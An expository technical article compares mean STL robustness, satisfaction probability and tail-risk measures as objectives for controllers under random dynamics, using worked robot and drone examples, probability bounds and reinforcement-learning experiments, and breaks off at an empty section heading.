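# Mean robustness, satisfaction probability and tail risk as objectives for controllers under random dynamics

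## From one trajectory's robustness to a distribution of robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot or the temperature in a chemical plant. Engineers use it to state exactly what a controller, the rule that chooses a machine's actions, must achieve and by when. Evaluating an STL requirement on a recorded run of the machine gives a signed number, the robustness ρ, which is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when the run violates it. The wider the margin, the larger the magnitude of ρ.

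Wheels slip and loads vary on real machines, so the same controller produces a range of ρ values, some likelier than others. Anyone who wants to train a controller, or to choose between two, has to reduce that range to a single figure. The obvious candidates are the average of ρ and the share of runs that meet the requirement, but where rare accidents do serious harm, a designer may care only about the worst runs. These figures can rank the same controllers differently, so picking one is a design decision that depends on what ρ measures.

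### One requirement, written out

A small robot moves on a factory floor with a wall along one side. Over the next four seconds it must stay at least 1 m from the wall and, at some point, come within 0.5 m of a goal. Its distance to the wall is w and its distance to the goal is g, both in metres.

The smallest parts of an STL formula are predicates, statements about a single instant of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is some real-valued function of the state x. The robot needs two of them: w − 1 ≥ 0 for the wall and 0.5 − g ≥ 0 for the goal. Designers join predicates with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and place them under operators that carry a time window. "Always", written G[a,b], means that the statement after it holds at every moment from a to b. "Eventually", written F[a,b], means that it holds at one such moment at least. The robot's requirement then reads

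φ = G[0,4] (w − 1 ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,4] (0.5 − g ≥ 0).

The full language also has an "until" operator, which the robot example doesn't need. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, credit STL to Maler and Nickovic (2004), who extended an older logic for discrete sequences to continuous signals and added explicit time limits.

The rules for ρ follow the structure of the formula from the inside out:

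- A predicate h(x) ≥ 0 has robustness h(x) at each instant.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

The last rule extends the third one over time, since "always" amounts to a repeated "and", and "eventually" to a repeated "or". Here is one run of the robot, sampled once a second.

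| Time (s) | w (m) | w − 1 | g (m) | 0.5 − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the wall, "always" gives the smallest entry in the third column, 0.3. For the goal, "eventually" gives the largest entry in the last column, 0.4. "And" gives the smaller of the two, so ρ = 0.3. The run meets the requirement and comes closest to violating it at second 2, as it passes the wall.

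A single moment determines a trajectory's robustness, so very different runs can have the same score. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that has to visit two regions in order while avoiding two others. Of six candidate paths, one crosses a forbidden region and has ρ = −0.15, while another narrowly avoids the same region and has ρ = 0.01. The other four take visibly different routes but all have ρ = 0.25.

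### What the sign, the size and a zero mean

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative.

The size of the robustness has a geometric meaning, which goes back to *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009). The paper uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL with the same minimum and maximum rules. Its opening example has two signals that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever they drop below −10. Both meet this requirement, but one does so by such a small margin that a little bounded noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas measure this margin as the distance from a satisfying signal to the nearest signal that violates the formula, where the distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any instant. The margin is the radius of a tube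 around the satisfying signal, and every other signal inside the tube also satisfies the formula.

Computing this distance directly requires describing the set of all violating signals, which is rarely practical. The minimum and maximum rules avoid this step. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the resulting number never exceeds the true distance in absolute value, so changing the signal by less than this number cannot alter whether it satisfies the requirement. The robot's run still passes if each of the five recorded positions shifts by less than 0.3 m, in any direction and independently of the others. It fails if the position at second 2 shifts slightly more than 0.3 m towards the wall.

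A safe radius can still be smaller than the true one. For example, a signal that stays at 0 satisfies the requirement that it always lie in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1). The two intervals together cover (−2, 2), so the signal can move by up to 2 before it fails. But each interval has an edge at distance 1 from the signal, so the computed ρ is max(1, 1) = 1. Fainekos and Pappas show that the computed value equals the true distance for satisfied formulas built from "and" and "always" alone. For other formulas, a positive ρ is a margin the trajectory certainly has, and the true margin may be larger.

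When ρ = 0, the trajectory may satisfy or violate the specification. Renganathan (2026) shows this in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* with the predicate x ≥ 5. At x = 5, the predicate is true and its negation, x < 5, is false, but both have robustness 0. The trajectory is exactly on the boundary, and its robustness doesn't indicate whether the boundary counts as inside. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)", which every signal satisfies, though a signal that stays at 0 has ρ = 0.

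### The designer's units

ρ can be read as a radius only if h is a distance. Fainekos and Pappas ensure this by scoring every predicate by the signed distance to the edge of the region where it holds. In STL as engineers use it, h can be any function with the right sign. Suppose the robot's designer had written the wall predicate as w² − 1 ≥ 0. It is true in the same situations as before, but the margin at second 2 is now 0.69 instead of 0.3. The smallest margin is now the one at the goal, so ρ for the whole run rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The robot's trajectory hasn't changed, and 0.4 m is not a safe radius. Renganathan's perturbation bound accounts for the choice of h. A disturbance of size d changes ρ by at most C·d, where the constant C depends on the formula and on how steeply its predicate functions change.

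Mixed units make matters worse, because ρ carries the units of whatever the predicates compare. As Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues point out in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026), a minimum over metres and percentages has no direct physical meaning. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives an example in which a robot must be beyond position 5 on a track of length 10 and have more than 30% battery. At position 6 the position margin is 1, so ρ = 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%. Dividing each margin by the range of its variable fixes this. The position margin becomes 0.1 and the margin for a battery at 31% becomes 0.01, so the battery margin determines the minimum.

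Rescaling also helps with extreme thresholds. In *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), the signals mostly stay between −3 and 3, so the predicates x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are practically equally false, yet their robustness values differ by a factor of about a million. The paper therefore applies tanh to the robustness of every predicate, which squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. Because tanh is increasing and odd, it commutes with minima, maxima and sign flips, so the new robustness of a whole formula is tanh(ρ). This preserves the sign of each trajectory's robustness and the order of any two trajectories. It does affect averages over many trajectories, because a run with an enormous margin now counts for little more than a run with a comfortable one.

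### Adding chance

Everything so far concerns a single run. The usual model for a controlled system with random behaviour is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. This probability does not depend on earlier history. Textbook versions, such as the one in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), add a reward for each step and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

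The controller here is a policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the policy from a start state to the end of a fixed horizon. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) draw the start state at random, run the policy for H steps, and evaluate STL formulas on the resulting finite sequence of states.

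Episodes under a fixed policy still differ because the start state and every transition are random. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) also makes the time between observations random. Each episode produces one trajectory, which has one value of ρ, so the policy produces a probability distribution over ρ.

The factory robot gives a small example if we add a wet patch to the floor where it passes closest to the wall. With probability 0.7 the robot crosses without slipping, with probability 0.2 it slides 0.2 m towards the wall, and with probability 0.1 it slides 0.5 m. After either slide, it steers back to its planned path by the next second. The wall margin at second 2 is then 0.3, 0.1 or −0.2. No other margin affects ρ, so these three values, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, are the entire distribution of ρ for this policy.

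Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, extended robustness to random systems in this way, with a focus on biology. One of their examples is the Schlögl system, a network of four chemical reactions that settles by chance at either a high or a low number of molecules. The formula F[0,10] G[0,15] (X ≥ 300) states that at some point in the first 10 time units, the molecule count X begins a stretch of 15 time units in which it never drops below 300. About 46% of simulated runs satisfy it. A system that always hovered around 300 could produce the same percentage, but the distribution of ρ distinguishes the two cases. For the Schlögl system it has two distinct humps, with successful runs clearing the threshold by about 170 molecules on average and failed runs missing it by about 240.

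Robustness has a distribution only if ρ is a random variable, meaning that probabilities such as P(ρ ≥ 0) are defined. Lindemann and colleagues prove that this holds for every STL formula in discrete time. In continuous time, they require bounded time windows and signals that are right-continuous with left limits, which still allows jumps. The randomness can come from one unknown parameter instead of entering at each step, as in their example of a discharging capacitor whose resistor has an unknown value. Each draw of that value fully determines the voltage curve, and 100,000 draws give a histogram of robustness.

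Occasionally a formula gives the distribution outright. Renganathan treats a quantity that starts at x and wanders as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with volatility σ. The probability that it stays at or above a level L for a time T is

2Φ((x − L) / (σ√T)) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and x is at least L. Suppose a robot's distance to the wall behaves like this, starting at 2 m with σ√T equal to 1 m. It keeps its 1 m clearance with probability 0.68. Having ρ ≥ 0.5 is the same as keeping a clearance of 1.5 m, so putting 1.5 in place of L gives P(ρ ≥ 0.5) = 0.38. Repeating this for other levels traces out the whole distribution.

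Trained controllers rarely allow a formula of this kind, so researchers simulate many episodes and count the successes. Renganathan applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to this count. With N independent episodes, the observed share of successes differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). By this bound, estimating the probability to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 episodes. Episodes with ρ exactly 0 may or may not be successes, so the true satisfaction probability lies between P(ρ > 0) and P(ρ ≥ 0). These are equal when ρ = 0 has probability zero.

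Work on controllers repeatedly uses four summaries of the distribution, illustrated here with the robot on the wet floor. Mean robustness, E[ρ], is the average of ρ over episodes, here 0.21. The satisfaction probability p is the chance that an episode meets the requirement, here 0.9. The δ-quantile, called value-at-risk in finance, is the value of ρ that marks off the worst fraction δ of episodes; for δ = 0.2 it is 0.1. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of ρ over that worst fraction, here −0.05, because half of the worst fifth of episodes score −0.2 and the other half 0.1. Lindemann and colleagues compute their risk measures on −ρ, where lower is better, so the bad episodes lie in the upper tail of their distributions. On ρ itself, the bad episodes lie in the lower tail, and a higher value is better for all four summaries.

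## How mean robustness and satisfaction probability come apart

Mean robustness and the satisfaction probability p both rise when a controller turns a failed run into a successful one. But the mean also depends on the margin by which each run succeeds or fails, which does not affect p. A controller can therefore raise its mean robustness while failing more often, so optimising whichever measure is easier to compute may not improve the other.

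### Splitting the mean

Suppose that ρ equals 0 with probability zero. Let m be the average margin over the runs that meet the requirement, and let d be the average depth of violation over the runs that don't, written as a positive number. Successful runs make up a share p of all runs and failed runs the remaining 1 − p, so

E[ρ] = p·m − (1 − p)·d.

For the robot on the wet floor, p = 0.9 and d = 0.2. The average robustness of the successful runs is m = (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.256. The successes contribute 0.23 to the mean and the failures subtract 0.02, which gives the 0.21 found earlier.

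Bartocci and colleagues give this equation and consider m and d better indicators of how strongly a system satisfies or violates a formula than the overall mean. They also warn that the mean can be large even when p is small. For example, a system with ρ = 10 in 20% of its runs and ρ = −1 in the rest has a mean of 1.2 but violates the formula in 80% of its runs.

Some evaluation methods keep the parts separate. *ROVER* (2025) describes how a regulator can test a robot policy without access to its internals. For each requirement, the regulator computes the average robustness over all test runs, the worst violation, and the average robustness over the failing runs alone, which is −d. If all three are strongly negative, the regulator recommends improving the policy.

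### Three controllers for a landing drone

A drone has to land within 1 m of the centre of a pad. Its robustness ρ is 1 m minus its distance from the centre at touchdown, so a perfect landing has ρ = 1 and a landing 3 m away has ρ = −2. Three controllers are available.

| Controller | Successful landings | Failed landings | E[ρ] | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ρ = 1.0, probability 0.90 | ρ = −2.0, probability 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
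| B | ρ = 0.3, probability 0.99 | ρ = −0.1, probability 0.01 | 0.296 | 0.99 |
| C | ρ = 0.3, probability 0.995 | ρ = −6.0, probability 0.005 | 0.2685 | 0.995 |

The mean ranks them A, B, C. The satisfaction probability ranks them C, B, A, exactly the reverse.

Controller A has the higher mean because nine in ten of its landings are dead centre. Those landings contribute 0.9 to the mean, and the failures subtract only 0.2. A's mean would fall to B's level only if its failures were just over three times as deep, at ρ = −6.04, which would put the drone about 7 m from the pad's centre one time in ten.

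The decomposition also shows that, with m and d fixed, mean robustness falls by (m + d)/100 for each percentage point lost from p. For B this is 0.004, or 4 mm. Maximising the mean would therefore favour one more failure in every hundred landings if B's successful landings came just over 4 mm closer to the centre, a trade that few designers who wrote "within 1 m" had in mind.

Near misses subtract very little from mean robustness. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that under random dynamics, a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin and otherwise barely fails can have a higher mean than one that always succeeds by a small margin. For example, a drone that lands dead centre half the time and 1.01 m out the other half has a mean robustness of 0.495, while one that always lands 0.7 m out never fails but has a mean of 0.3.

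The satisfaction probability p is not always the better measure. C fails half as often as B, but its failures leave the drone 7 m from the centre of the pad, whereas B's leave it 10 cm outside the edge. Both kinds of failure reduce p equally. If there is a road beside the pad, B may well be the sensible choice, and it has the higher mean robustness of the two.

### Changing the scale

The ranking of controllers by mean robustness also depends on how the designer scores margins. Replacing ρ with an increasing function of ρ that keeps its sign doesn't change which landings succeed, so p stays the same, but the mean can change a great deal. The table below applies several such functions to the same three controllers. Its last row uses a function that keeps only the distinction between success and failure.

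| Score for each landing | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.700 | 0.296 | 0.269 | A |
| ρ, capped at 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.296 | 0.269 | B |
| ρ, capped at 0.3 and floored at −0.3 | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.297 | C |
| tanh(ρ), with ρ in metres | 0.589 | 0.287 | 0.285 | A |
| tanh(ρ), with ρ in decimetres | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.985 | C |
| 1 if ρ ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.995 | C |

With the cap at 0.3, a landing 70 cm from the centre scores the same as any closer one. Controller A then gets no credit for its precision and drops to last place. Adding a floor at −0.3 makes a large miss score the same as a moderate one. C's rare 7 m misses then lower its score very little, and it moves narrowly ahead of B.

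The two rows with tanh use the rescaling from *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*. Changing the unit from metres to decimetres multiplies every controller's raw robustness by ten, which preserves their order, but it reverses the order of their tanh scores. In metres, the margins are 0.3 and 1.0, where tanh is still rising, so A's precision affects its score. In decimetres, they are 3 and 10, where tanh is almost flat, so the score depends mostly on whether the drone landed on the pad.

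In the last row, the mean score is the satisfaction probability p. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) uses this step function to write p as an expected value, but treats maximising p and maximising mean robustness as two separate problems. Since p is the mean of a very coarse score, the mean of capped or squashed robustness is, as an objective, between p and the mean of raw robustness.

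Maximising mean robustness is therefore an incomplete objective until the designer has fixed the functions inside the predicates, whereas p depends only on the signs of those functions. Bartocci and colleagues make a related point when they call the choice of these functions an integral part of the formula.

### How closely the two move in a real model

Controllers A, B and C were constructed so that mean robustness and satisfaction probability would diverge. The two measures mostly move together in the Schlögl system, the chemical network with a high and a low state. With the threshold at 300 molecules, Bartocci and colleagues report p = 0.4552, m = 169.89 and d = 239.52. The decomposition pm − (1 − p)d gives 77.3 − 130.5 = −53.2, which matches their reported mean of −53.15 up to rounding.

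That mean lies between the two humps of the distribution and is typical of neither successful nor failed runs. Its sign is also a poor guide to whether most runs succeed. If m and d stayed at these values, the mean would remain negative until p passed 0.585, because failed runs miss the requirement by more, on average, than successful runs exceed it. A system that met the requirement in 55% of its runs would still have a negative mean.

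Bartocci and colleagues then vary one parameter at a time, with 10,000 simulated runs for each setting, and compare mean robustness with p. When they raise the threshold from 50 to 600 molecules in steps of 10, the correlation is about 0.84 and the points follow an S-shaped curve. When they vary the rate constant of the reaction that produces the molecule, the correlation is 0.97 and the points lie near a straight line.

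The shape of the first curve follows from the formula. For each run, let M be the highest level that the molecule count maintains for 15 time units, starting within the first 10. The robustness is M − k, where k is the threshold. M doesn't depend on k, so raising the threshold by 10 lowers the mean robustness by exactly 10. The satisfaction probability, p = P(M ≥ k), falls by the share of runs whose M lies between the old and new thresholds. That share is large where the distribution of M has a hump and small in the gap between humps. Plotting p against the mean robustness therefore traces the distribution of M, and the correlation of 0.84 measures how far this distribution is from uniform over the range of thresholds.

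The decomposition probably explains the straight line in the second experiment. A faster production reaction sends more runs to the high state. If the two humps stay roughly in place and only their weights change, m and d are nearly constant, so the mean is roughly linear in p, with slope m + d.

A third sweep used the Repressilator, a synthetic genetic clock in which three genes repress one another. The researchers varied a time limit in the formula and again found a correlation between the mean and p.

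High correlations like these are evidence only about the kind of change that produced them. Each sweep varies a single parameter, and in two of the three sweeps that parameter is part of the requirement, not the system. An optimiser that searches over whole policies can change p, m and d separately, as the differences between A, B and C show. When Bartocci and colleagues later tuned the Schlögl system, they penalised settings whose satisfaction probability fell below a minimum, rather than relying on the correlation.

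Trained controllers can also differ in mean robustness when their satisfaction probabilities p are nearly equal. Bozkurt and colleagues compared two variants of their training method on five simulated tasks. Their satisfaction rates were generally close, but the variant that uses robustness values to track progress through the task typically reached higher robustness. If both policies almost always succeed, then p ≈ 1 and the mean is close to m, so a difference in the mean reflects a difference in the margin on successful runs, which a designer would want to know.

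### What a good mean guarantees

Although a higher mean doesn't imply a higher p, a high enough mean rules out a low p. Two bounds make this precise under different additional assumptions about ρ.

The first needs a ceiling. Suppose that ρ can never exceed some positive number b. Every successful run then contributes at most b to the mean and every failed run contributes at most 0, so E[ρ] ≤ b·p, and hence

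p ≥ E[ρ] / b.

The drone can't land closer than dead centre, so b = 1. Controller A must therefore satisfy the requirement with probability at least 0.70. Its true probability is 0.90, and the 0.20 difference equals the amount its failures subtract from the mean. This is the best bound that the mean and b alone can give, because a drone that landed dead centre 70% of the time and barely missed the pad otherwise would have nearly the same mean as A.

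Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a version of this bound for the reward they use in training. A run's score is its scaled and discounted final robustness minus a penalty for any safety violations. The score is never positive on a failing run, so the same argument applies, with b as the highest score any feasible run can reach. They call the bound loose under random dynamics.

The second bound, due to Cantelli, replaces the ceiling with the standard deviation σ of ρ. If the mean μ is positive,

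p ≥ μ² / (μ² + σ²).

To prove it, let Y = μ − ρ, which has mean 0 and variance σ². A failed run has Y ≥ μ. For any t ≥ 0, such a run also has (Y + t)² ≥ (μ + t)². The average of (Y + t)² over all runs is σ² + t², and failed runs alone contribute at least (1 − p)(μ + t)² to it. Therefore

1 − p ≤ (σ² + t²) / (μ + t)².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = σ²/μ, where it equals σ² / (μ² + σ²). Subtracting this value from 1 gives the bound.

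For controller A, the mean is 0.7 and the average of ρ² is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so σ² = 1.3 − 0.49 = 0.81. Cantelli's bound is 0.49 / 1.3, or about 0.38, which is much weaker than the bound of 0.70 from the ceiling. The comparison differs for the other two controllers.

| Controller | True p | Bound from the ceiling b = 1 | Cantelli's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.377 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.296 | 0.982 |
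| C | 0.995 | 0.2685 | 0.267 |

B has a low mean but hardly varies, so Cantelli's bound gives a guarantee within one percentage point of its true satisfaction probability. C's successful landings are identical to B's, but one 7 m miss in every 200 landings raises its standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.44 and makes its guarantee much weaker. As a result, the controller that succeeds most often has the weakest guarantee.

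If a designer can observe only the mean and the spread, a low mean with little variation may be better evidence of reliability than a high mean with a lot of variation. The ceiling bound becomes useful when the mean is close to b. A mean of 0.95 on the drone's task would guarantee at least 95% successful landings. When the mean is negative, as in the Schlögl example, neither bound gives a useful lower limit on the satisfaction probability.

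### A proof that they agree, and its gap

Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) state a much stronger result in Proposition 1 of *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. They write that, under three assumptions, the policy that maximises mean robustness also maximises the satisfaction probability.

They consider a robot with unknown random dynamics and divide its surroundings into cells. A state in their model is the sequence of the last few cells the robot visited, long enough to evaluate an inner requirement ψ. The proposition covers formulas that say "ψ holds at some point before the deadline", so a run's robustness is the highest robustness value ψ reaches during it.

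The assumptions are as follows.

- For each state, either every trajectory through those cells satisfies ψ or none does.
- The robustness of ψ is bounded above and below.
- States nearer to satisfaction, or deeper inside it, have better robustness. Outside the satisfying set, the distance is the number of moves to the nearest satisfying state. Inside, it is minus the number of moves needed to get there from outside. A state with a smaller distance must have at least as high a probability of exceeding any given robustness level.

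Jones and colleagues split the mean into a term for satisfying states, multiplied by p, and a term for the others, multiplied by 1 − p. They then differentiate with respect to p while holding the conditional terms fixed. In the notation used here, the derivative is m + d, which is positive. (The integral over negative values has the wrong sign in the published proof, but the derivative is still positive after correcting it.) From this they conclude that any policy with a higher mean also has a higher p.

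The conclusion would follow if m and d were constants, but both depend on the policy because different policies reach different satisfying states. Changing the policy changes p, m and d together, and a rise in m can outweigh a fall in p.

In the following small example, all three assumptions hold but the conclusion is false. Four cells lie in a row: a small target region, the robot's start, and the outer and inner cells of a large target region. A fifth, muddy cell borders only the start. The robot must enter either target region within two moves, and each cell has a fixed robustness.

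| Cell | Signed distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Inner cell of the large region | −2 | 1.0 |
| Outer cell of the large region | −1 | 0.1 |
| Small region | −1 | 0.1 |
| Start | 1 | −0.2 |
| Mud | 2 | −0.2 |

Every cell lies wholly inside or outside the targets, the values are bounded, and robustness never increases as the distance grows. A move towards the small region succeeds with probability 0.95, and one towards the large region with probability 0.6. If a move fails, the robot slides into the mud and stays there. Once in the outer cell of the large region, it always reaches the inner cell on its second move. The robot cannot visit both regions in two moves.

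Heading for the large region gives

E[ρ] = 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52, with p = 0.6.

Heading for the small region gives

E[ρ] = 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.085, with p = 0.95.

Maximizing the mean sends the robot to the large region, where it fails 40% of the time, although a policy that fails only 5% of the time is available. The derivative in the proof is correct for a fixed destination, where less mud on the way would raise both p and the mean. But switching from the large region to the small one also lowers the margin m from 1.0 to 0.1. The two objectives would agree if the small region offered a margin of at least 0.56.

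Jones and colleagues present the proposition as a result for a certain class of systems, but these three assumptions do not define such a class. Their simulations, in which training on robustness did at least as well on p, do not depend on the proposition.

### When the two do agree

The third assumption puts the robot's states in order. Agreement follows from a corresponding order on policies. Suppose that one policy has at least as high a probability as every other policy of exceeding each level x of robustness:

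P(ρ > x) under this policy ≥ P(ρ > x) under any other, for every x.

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Letting x approach 0 from below shows that the policy has the highest P(ρ ≥ 0), which is the satisfaction probability when ρ = 0 has probability zero. For the mean, write

E[ρ] = ∫₀^∞ P(ρ > x) dx − ∫₋∞^0 P(ρ ≤ x) dx.

Dominance makes the first integral as large as possible and the second as small as possible, so the policy has the highest mean. If another policy has the same mean, the two distributions must be identical, because any difference between them would change the integrals. Every policy that maximises the mean therefore maximises p. This agreement still holds under any increasing rescaling of ρ that keeps the means finite, so it does not depend on units or caps.

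Dominance is a demanding condition. In the mud example, neither region dominates the other, because the small region has the higher probability at x = 0 (0.95 against 0.6) and the large region has the higher probability at x = 0.5 (0.6 against 0). Neither of landing controllers B and C dominates the other either, because B is more likely to avoid a miss of more than 2 m, while C is more likely to land on the pad.

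Dominance holds, for example, when policies shift the distribution of ρ without changing its shape. If ρ is normally distributed with the same σ under every policy, then p = Φ(E[ρ]/σ), and the two objectives give the same ranking. If σ differs between policies, the objectives can rank them differently even without rare disasters. A policy with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.0 succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a policy with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2.

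Mean robustness and satisfaction probability can agree even without dominance. If every policy has the same m and the same d, mean robustness increases linearly with p, and the step in the proof by Jones and colleagues is then valid. This is the case for a task with one way to succeed and one way to fail.

Removing randomness from the dynamics can also prevent the two objectives from conflicting. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that if transitions are deterministic, the set of actions is finite, and almost every start state allows a run with a positive score, then every policy that maximises expected return satisfies the requirement with probability one. The start state may still be random. Once it is known, each sequence of actions leads to a single run, so the best policy takes the run with the highest score. That score is positive, and a failing run can't have a positive score. The robot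 beside the mud, by contrast, has to accept a 40% risk of failure to have any chance at the larger margin.

Under random dynamics, the effect of seeking a larger margin on reliability depends largely on whether the two have a common cause. Jones and colleagues point to such a link in one of their simulated tasks. A robot deep inside a region has a larger margin than one near the edge, and noise is also less likely to push it out over the next three steps, so seeking margin improves reliability. In the example with the mud, seeking the larger margin reduces reliability because it lies at the end of a riskier route.

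## Why learners trained on robustness often satisfy more often

In some experiments, learners trained to maximise mean robustness reached a higher satisfaction probability p than learners trained to maximise p itself, even though the optimal policy for p satisfies the requirement at least as often as any other policy. This is possible because a learner has a limited number of episodes and rarely finds the best policy for its objective. How close it gets depends partly on the objective, since some objectives provide far more information per episode than others.

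### What the policy has to remember

STL requirements violate the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the current state contains everything a policy needs. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of a robot at x = 2 that must reach x > 3 before a deadline. With one step left it has to head straight for the target, but at the start it has time to move away first, so the best action depends on the time remaining. If the robot must also stay in the target for several steps, the best action depends on where it has just been.

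Both Jones and colleagues and Aksaray and colleagues solve the second problem by letting each state hold the last τ observations instead of one. They consider formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", where the inner formula φ looks ahead over a limited horizon hrz(φ). If observations arrive every Δt time units, Aksaray and colleagues set

τ = ⌈hrz(φ) / Δt⌉ + 1.

For an inner formula with a horizon of two steps, τ = 3, and the last three observations are enough to compute its robustness. Each move drops the oldest observation and adds a new one, so the probability of each next τ-state depends only on the current τ-state and the action. Standard learning algorithms then apply again.

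Remembering past cells increases the number of states. In one of Aksaray and colleagues' tasks, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The grid has 16 cells but 676 three-cell paths. A memory of ten cells would need about 479 million states.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) avoids the window. The method first constructs a tube, a region of the state space that moves and changes size over time, such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. If the tube at time t is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward for being at x is proportional to r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖, which is positive inside the ball and largest at its centre. The policy then needs only the current state and the time. However, the tube commits the controller to one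 way of meeting the requirement before training starts, even though trajectories outside it may also satisfy the formula.

### Two rewards for the same run

Suppose a robot has to keep visiting two regions in turn throughout an episode. In one run it arrives slightly late for one visit, and in another it never leaves its corner. A learner that maximises p scores both runs 0. A learner that maximises mean robustness might score them −0.1 and −3, so it can favour the behaviour in the first run.

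A learner rewarded only for satisfying the requirement gets the same reward from every episode until its first success. If one exploratory run in 10,000 satisfies the requirement, the chance of seeing a success in 1,200 episodes is only 11%. Jones and colleagues describe this as a random search, which takes longer when fewer policies satisfy the requirement. They say robustness makes the search directed by giving "partial credit" for near misses.

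Partial credit also matters when the requirement is impossible to meet, for example because the designer set the deadline a second too early. Every policy then has p = 0, so they all maximise the satisfaction probability. Mean robustness still ranks the policies, and the one that comes closest on average ranks highest.

### The first experiments

Jones and colleagues tested the two objectives on a simulated robot that moves between grid cells with a noisy heading. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each pair of state and action and updates it from experience. In the first task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a few steps. In the second, it had to enter a blue region and a green region every 4 time units over an interval of 12.

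Aksaray and colleagues ran a similar pair of tasks on grids where each move goes as intended with probability 0.93. Wang, Li and colleagues later trained the same kind of learner for longer in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their objectives differ slightly in also requiring a run to tolerate small delays. The table compares the resulting policies, with the training objective in brackets.

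| Study and task | Episodes | p (trained on p) | p (trained on ρ) | Mean ρ (trained on p) | Mean ρ (trained on ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, reaching a region | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.262 |
| Jones and colleagues, repeated visits | 1,200 | 0 | 1 | −0.643 | 0.105 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, reaching a region | 1,700 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 1.497 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, repeated visits | 2,000 | 0.732 | 0.936 | 0.084 | 0.422 |
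| Wang and colleagues, reaching a region | 10,000 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.994 | 1.274 |
| Wang and colleagues, repeated visits | 10,000 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.043 | 0.079 |

When the robot only has to reach a region, both objectives work but differ in the margin they produce. In Aksaray and colleagues' version, the target is a block of four cells in the corner of the grid. The three cells nearest the edge of the block have a robustness of 0.5, and the one in the far corner has 1.5. Mean robustness was 0.523 for the probability learner and 1.497 for the robustness learner, which indicates that the probability learner usually just entered the block, while the robustness learner almost always went on to the far corner. Going further does not increase p, so the probability objective does not reward it.

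In Jones and colleagues' experiment, when the requirement involved repeated visits, the learner that maximised satisfaction probability never satisfied it in testing, while the learner that maximised mean robustness always did.

In Aksaray and colleagues' version, each of the two regions is a single cell, and the model places the robot at the centre of whichever cell it occupies, so every successful run has a robustness of exactly 0.5. A learner can therefore raise its mean robustness only by failing less often or less badly. Splitting the reported means into successes and failures gives an average depth of violation of about 1.05 for the probability learner and 0.72 for the robustness learner. The task is thus close to the case in which every policy has the same margins and the two objectives agree, and the graded robustness reward served mostly as a more informative signal for p.

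The two probability learners also received different rewards, which may explain why one reached 0.732 and the other 0. Jones and colleagues note that a run that almost alternates between the regions earns no reward. Aksaray and colleagues instead reward every step according to whether the last three cells satisfy the inner formula (or, for mean robustness, by an exponential function of its robustness). A run with one late visit therefore still earns some reward for its other steps.

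### How much the early results prove

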